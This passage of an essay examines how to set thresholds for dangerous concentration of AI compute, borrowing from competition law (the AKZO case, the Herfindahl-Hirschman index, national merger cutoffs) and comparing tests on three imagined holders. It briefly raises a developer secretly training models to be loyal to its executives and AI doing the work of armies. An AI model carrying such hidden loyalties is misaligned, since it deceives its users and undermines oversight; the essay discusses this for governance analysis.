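A bright line is also hard to argue away, which may matter most for AI. A company with nearly half of the world's compute would be very rich, and the officials judging it might rely on its AI for advice, as the council relies on Apex's AI in the 80,000 Hours story. A limit set years earlier might have stopped the merger in that story.

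A company can stop just short of a 50% cutoff, at 49%, and be nearly as powerful as if it had crossed it. A company with 55% of the world's chips could also sell 6 percentage points' worth to a friendly firm and lease them back. Its owner share would drop to 49%, though its user share could stay at 55%. US competition agencies worry about similar manoeuvres. According to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* (2026), they have signalled interest in new rules for "acquihires", in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up, because such deals "may be structured to avoid" the reporting requirement.

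A company can also dispute the count, as the best-known case about a 50% share shows.

### How competition law draws its lines

In late 1979 the Dutch chemicals group AKZO threatened to sell flour additives below cost unless ECS, a much smaller British competitor that relied mainly on flour additives, stopped selling organic peroxides to plastics makers. The European Court of Justice's *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1991) established that a 50% market share is by itself evidence of a dominant position, barring exceptional circumstances. AKZO had held about 50% of the peroxides market for years. The European Commission had pointed out that this was "equivalent to all the remaining producers put together", which is close to the argument for setting the threshold at half of AI compute.

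AKZO replied that peroxides weren't one market, because customers couldn't substitute one peroxide for another. The court disagreed, partly because AKZO had calculated its share across all peroxides together in its internal documents.

A company that is dominant under EU law is much less powerful than an actor that could prevail over all its rivals combined. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) define dominance as the power to behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Dominance itself is legal, but a dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition and breaks the law if it abuses its position.

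Other authorities set different cutoffs, and for different purposes. The US rule in the table uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration.

| Law | Share | What follows | Harm it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK merger control | Over 25% of supply, if the merger increases it, or 33% for one large company | The authority may investigate | A harmful merger that nobody examines |
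| US merger guidelines | Over 30% after the merger, if the index rises by more than 100 | The agencies presume the merger is illegal | A merger that weakens competition |
| German competition law | 40% for one company | The authority presumes dominance if its investigation is inconclusive | Harmful mergers and abuse of existing power |
| EU case law | 50% | The share is by itself evidence of dominance | Abuse of existing power |

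The UK figures come from *Mergers how they are investigated*, by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA assesses harm separately, so crossing the threshold doesn't show that a merger is harmful. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that the CMA has wide discretion over which goods or services to count, so the test isn't strictly about market share. According to Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom*, the government confirmed in May 2026 that it would narrow this discretion by introducing a closed list of criteria for calculating the share, but legislation has not yet followed.

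In the other three systems, the share creates a presumption that a company can rebut with evidence. Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Release New Merger Guidelines* notes that this is also true of the US cutoffs. Companies can also defend a merger by showing that one of them would otherwise fail, though Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) quotes an official who calls this standard "demanding".

The presumptions are rebuttable because market share is only a clue to power. It is a fairly good clue in ordinary markets, where an OECD paper on EU law points to a strong correlation between prices and large increases in share through mergers. But the European Commission warns that high shares may not last in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles. It also says that dominance is generally unlikely below 40%, but possible if, for instance, competitors face serious limits on their capacity.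 Total AI compute is growing quickly, which makes a high share less reliable as evidence of power, but companies can't easily get more chips, which makes a lower share more worrying.

Germany explains its own rules in the OECD's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024). Its competition authority has to investigate fully even when a company has more than 40% of the market, and it relies on the presumption of dominance only if the evidence is inconclusive. The presumption's main benefit is that it gives companies a strong reason to hand over information early. Germany doesn't use the presumptions when imposing fines, because an accused company gets the benefit of the doubt.

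These systems require a larger market share before they take stronger action. The UK can review a merger at a quarter of supply, while the EU court required half before it would treat market share alone as evidence of dominance. If this pattern is sensible, it may be a mistake to look for a single share at which control of AI compute becomes dangerous, because the share that justifies an audit could be much lower than the share that justifies breaking up a company.

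### Lines that moved

Competition authorities change their thresholds. Germany presumed that a firm with a third of the market was dominant until 2013, when it raised the threshold to 40% because experience had shown that firms with a third of the market usually weren't dominant. In 2023, the US agencies lowered their main concentration threshold from 2,500 to 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* adds that the threshold had also been 1,800 from 1982 to 2010, and that the guidelines' 30% market share threshold comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case.

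Compass Lexecon (2025), an economic consultancy, described the European Commission's 2024 draft guidelines as suggesting that only a share below 10% would typically rule out dominance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines* (2026) reports that the final version restored the 40% figure, which the Commission had used since 2009 but left out of the draft.

These cutoffs can still be useful, but a good one is based on experience with real cases. Germany could correct its cutoff because it had dealt with many companies near one third and had seen how they behaved. The majority threshold for AI compute is a guess that nobody can correct in this way, because there is no record of how companies behave with 40%, 50% or 60% of the world's supply.

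Regulators and courts enforcing competition law also have more time to reach the right decision. Nearly twelve years passed between AKZO's threats and the court's judgment. At recent growth rates, a fast buyer of chips could go from 10% of the world's compute to a majority in under two years.

### A market share is not a share of power

A 30% share is ordinary in many markets. A supermarket chain with 30% of a country's grocery sales might charge a little too much, and the government could fine it or make it sell some shops. But if a private company commanded 30% of the country's soldiers, few people would wait until it had half before acting. The supermarket chain depends on courts and police that it doesn't control, while the private army might defeat them. AI compute is more like groceries while AIs mostly answer questions and write software, but it becomes more like soldiers if AIs can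 do the work of armies, spies and police.

A company can also dominate a market without being dangerous. AKZO dominated the market for organic peroxides but posed no danger to any government, and ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines doesn't let it overpower anyone.

Competition law can also prohibit alliances against the largest company, since competitors that combine may be forming an illegal cartel or proposing a merger that the authorities would block. But in the argument for setting the threshold at half, such an alliance is the last check on the leader.

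### Where the concentration index fails

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, shows this difference in numbers. You square each company's percentage share and add the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab.

Suppose an actor has 40% of the world's AI compute and ten rivals have 6% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the shares, is 40² + 10 × 6², or 1,960. If the actor instead faces one rival with 60%, the index is 40² + 60², or 5,200. The second world is far more concentrated by this measure, but the 40% holder is much stronger in the first, where it has more than six times as much compute as any rival, than in the second, where its only rival has more compute than it does.

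If the ten rivals in the first world merged to resist the leader, the index would rise by 3,240, and US agencies would presume the merger illegal. That makes sense for markets, since two large companies may find it easier than eleven to keep prices high. But the index measures concentration across the whole market and doesn't show who is ahead.

Today's ownership of AI compute also scores well under 1,800 on the index. At the end of 2025, the five largest owners' shares gave a score of about 1,230, and the smaller owners would have added at most 150 or so. German law would be stricter, because it also presumes that three or fewer companies are dominant together if their combined share reaches 50%, and five or fewer if it reaches two thirds. The three largest owners of AI compute would meet the first test, and the five hyperscalers would meet the second. This is only an analogy, because the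 world's stock of chips isn't a market in the legal sense. But the companies could rebut the presumption by showing that they really compete with one another, which is much the same as showing that they aren't one actor.

The US rule has a further weakness, at least on paper. A company with 30% could buy twenty rivals with 1% each, one at a time, and reach 50% without any purchase raising the index by more than 98 points. The agencies can examine a series of purchases together, but only if someone notices the series.

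### Is share the wrong thing to measure?

Barnett's forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three kinds of concentration that people often confuse. Development is concentrated if a few organisations build most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated if a few companies run most of the AI that people use. Control is concentrated if a few people, or a single AI, decide what the world's AIs do. Barnett thinks development is becoming concentrated and service provision probably is too, but that control is still spread among the many users who give AIs their tasks.

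Compute shares don't fit this scheme exactly. A user share is most informative about development, since it shows which companies can train large models. An owner share is more informative about who could provide services. Neither measures control in Barnett's sense. A cloud company that owned 60% of the world's chips would be over the majority threshold even if control remained dispersed among millions of customers who chose what ran on them.

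A commenter objected that control depends on having the hardware and the models, because whoever has them can cut everyone else off. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over its servers but can't afford to take them back from its customers, since it depends on the rent they pay. Contracts and law could also protect customers, much as they protect bank deposits. He conceded that we might be mistaken about who has control, and that governments may have had it all along because they could nationalise AI. In his view, that would be a factual error and wouldn't undermine the distinction.

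He is right about the distinction, but if outsiders learn who controls the chips only when someone seizes them, as he concedes, they can't use control as an early warning. Dependence on customers also restrains an owner less if it expects to win something worth more than their business. And if a developer had secretly trained its models to be loyal to its executives, as *AI 2027* imagines, users would have less control than they thought.

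The second complaint is partly right. Compute share measures the means of taking control but doesn't show whether anyone has taken it. A better test would keep compute share, because outsiders can estimate it, and add measures of some of what it leaves out.

### Three holders, several tests

Such tests are easier to compare using three imagined holders, each in a separate world where the total stock of chips triples every year. The last row uses the formula for an actor's share a year ahead, assuming it keeps taking the same fraction of new chips.

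| | Incumbent | Bloc | Climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One company's management | Five competing companies in one country | One company's management |
| Share of running compute | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Largest rival's share | 12% | 15% | 30% |
| Share of new chips | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Share in a year | 33% | 60% | 47% |

The majority threshold flags only the Bloc, which may be the least dangerous of the three for now, because nobody can direct all its chips to one purpose. It misses the Incumbent, whose rivals are small and divided, and it won't flag the Climber for another 15 months.

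**A graded band** uses several thresholds instead of one. The European Commission proposed something similar for mergers in April 2026. In the draft described by National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026), a share is moderate from 10%, material from 25%, high from 40% and very high from 50%. The labels are only reference points for a fuller assessment, and the European Commission (2026) planned to finish its review by the end of the year.

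For compute, each higher band could bring a stronger response, perhaps a duty to report holdings at 25%, regular audits at 40% and limits on further purchases at 50%. This weakens the first complaint, because less depends on any one cutoff. The Climber would enter the 25% band in about six weeks, nearly 14 months before it reached 50%. But the Bloc would still rank as the most dangerous, and companies would have three cutoffs to dispute instead of one.

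**The lead over the largest rival** is 3.3 to 1 for the Incumbent and 4 to 1 for the Bloc, while the Climber is behind. The European Commission also treats a share much larger than any competitor's as relevant evidence of dominance. This test is easier to apply than a majority threshold because comparing two holders doesn't require an estimate of the world total. It also accounts for how divided the rivals are, which the majority threshold does not. But a company with 8% would have the same lead as the Bloc if its largest rival had 2%, although the rest of the world would have more than eleven times its compute. The test is also no use for the Climber, which will trail its largest rival until shortly before it has a large lead.

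**A compound test** combines share, growth and unified control. A strict version could require an actor to have at least 25% of the world's compute, a rising share, and one authority that can direct all of the actor's compute. This version flags none of the three actors. The Climber would qualify within weeks, but the Incumbent never would, because its share is falling. Missing the Incumbent is a bad mistake, since a company that expects to lose its advantage may have more reason to use it soon.

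A better test counts expected growth as well as current share. Suppose it flags any actor under unified control that has 40% of world AI compute now, or will have 40% within a year at its current rate of purchases. The Incumbent qualifies on its present share and the Climber on its expected one. The Bloc doesn't qualify, which is correct for now but could become wrong if its government took charge of the five companies.

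| Test | Incumbent | Bloc | Climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | No | Yes | No |
| Graded band | High | Very high | Moderate |
| Lead over largest rival | 3.3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Behind |
| Compound test, strict | No | No | No |
| Compound test, 40% now or within a year | Yes | No | Yes |

The compound test also loses much of the appeal of a bright line, because unified control is a matter of judgement and a government could dispute it for years. Competition law suggests a way round this, which is to shift the burden of proof to the holder. Anyone who had 40% of the world's compute, or was due to have it within a year, would be presumed to be a danger, and a group of companies from the same country would count as one holder until it showed otherwise. The Climber could rebut the presumption by proving that it had cancelled its orders. The Bloc's government could rebut it by showing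 that it had no legal power to direct the companies, but it would have to make its case again whenever it declared an emergency or passed a law that gave it that power.
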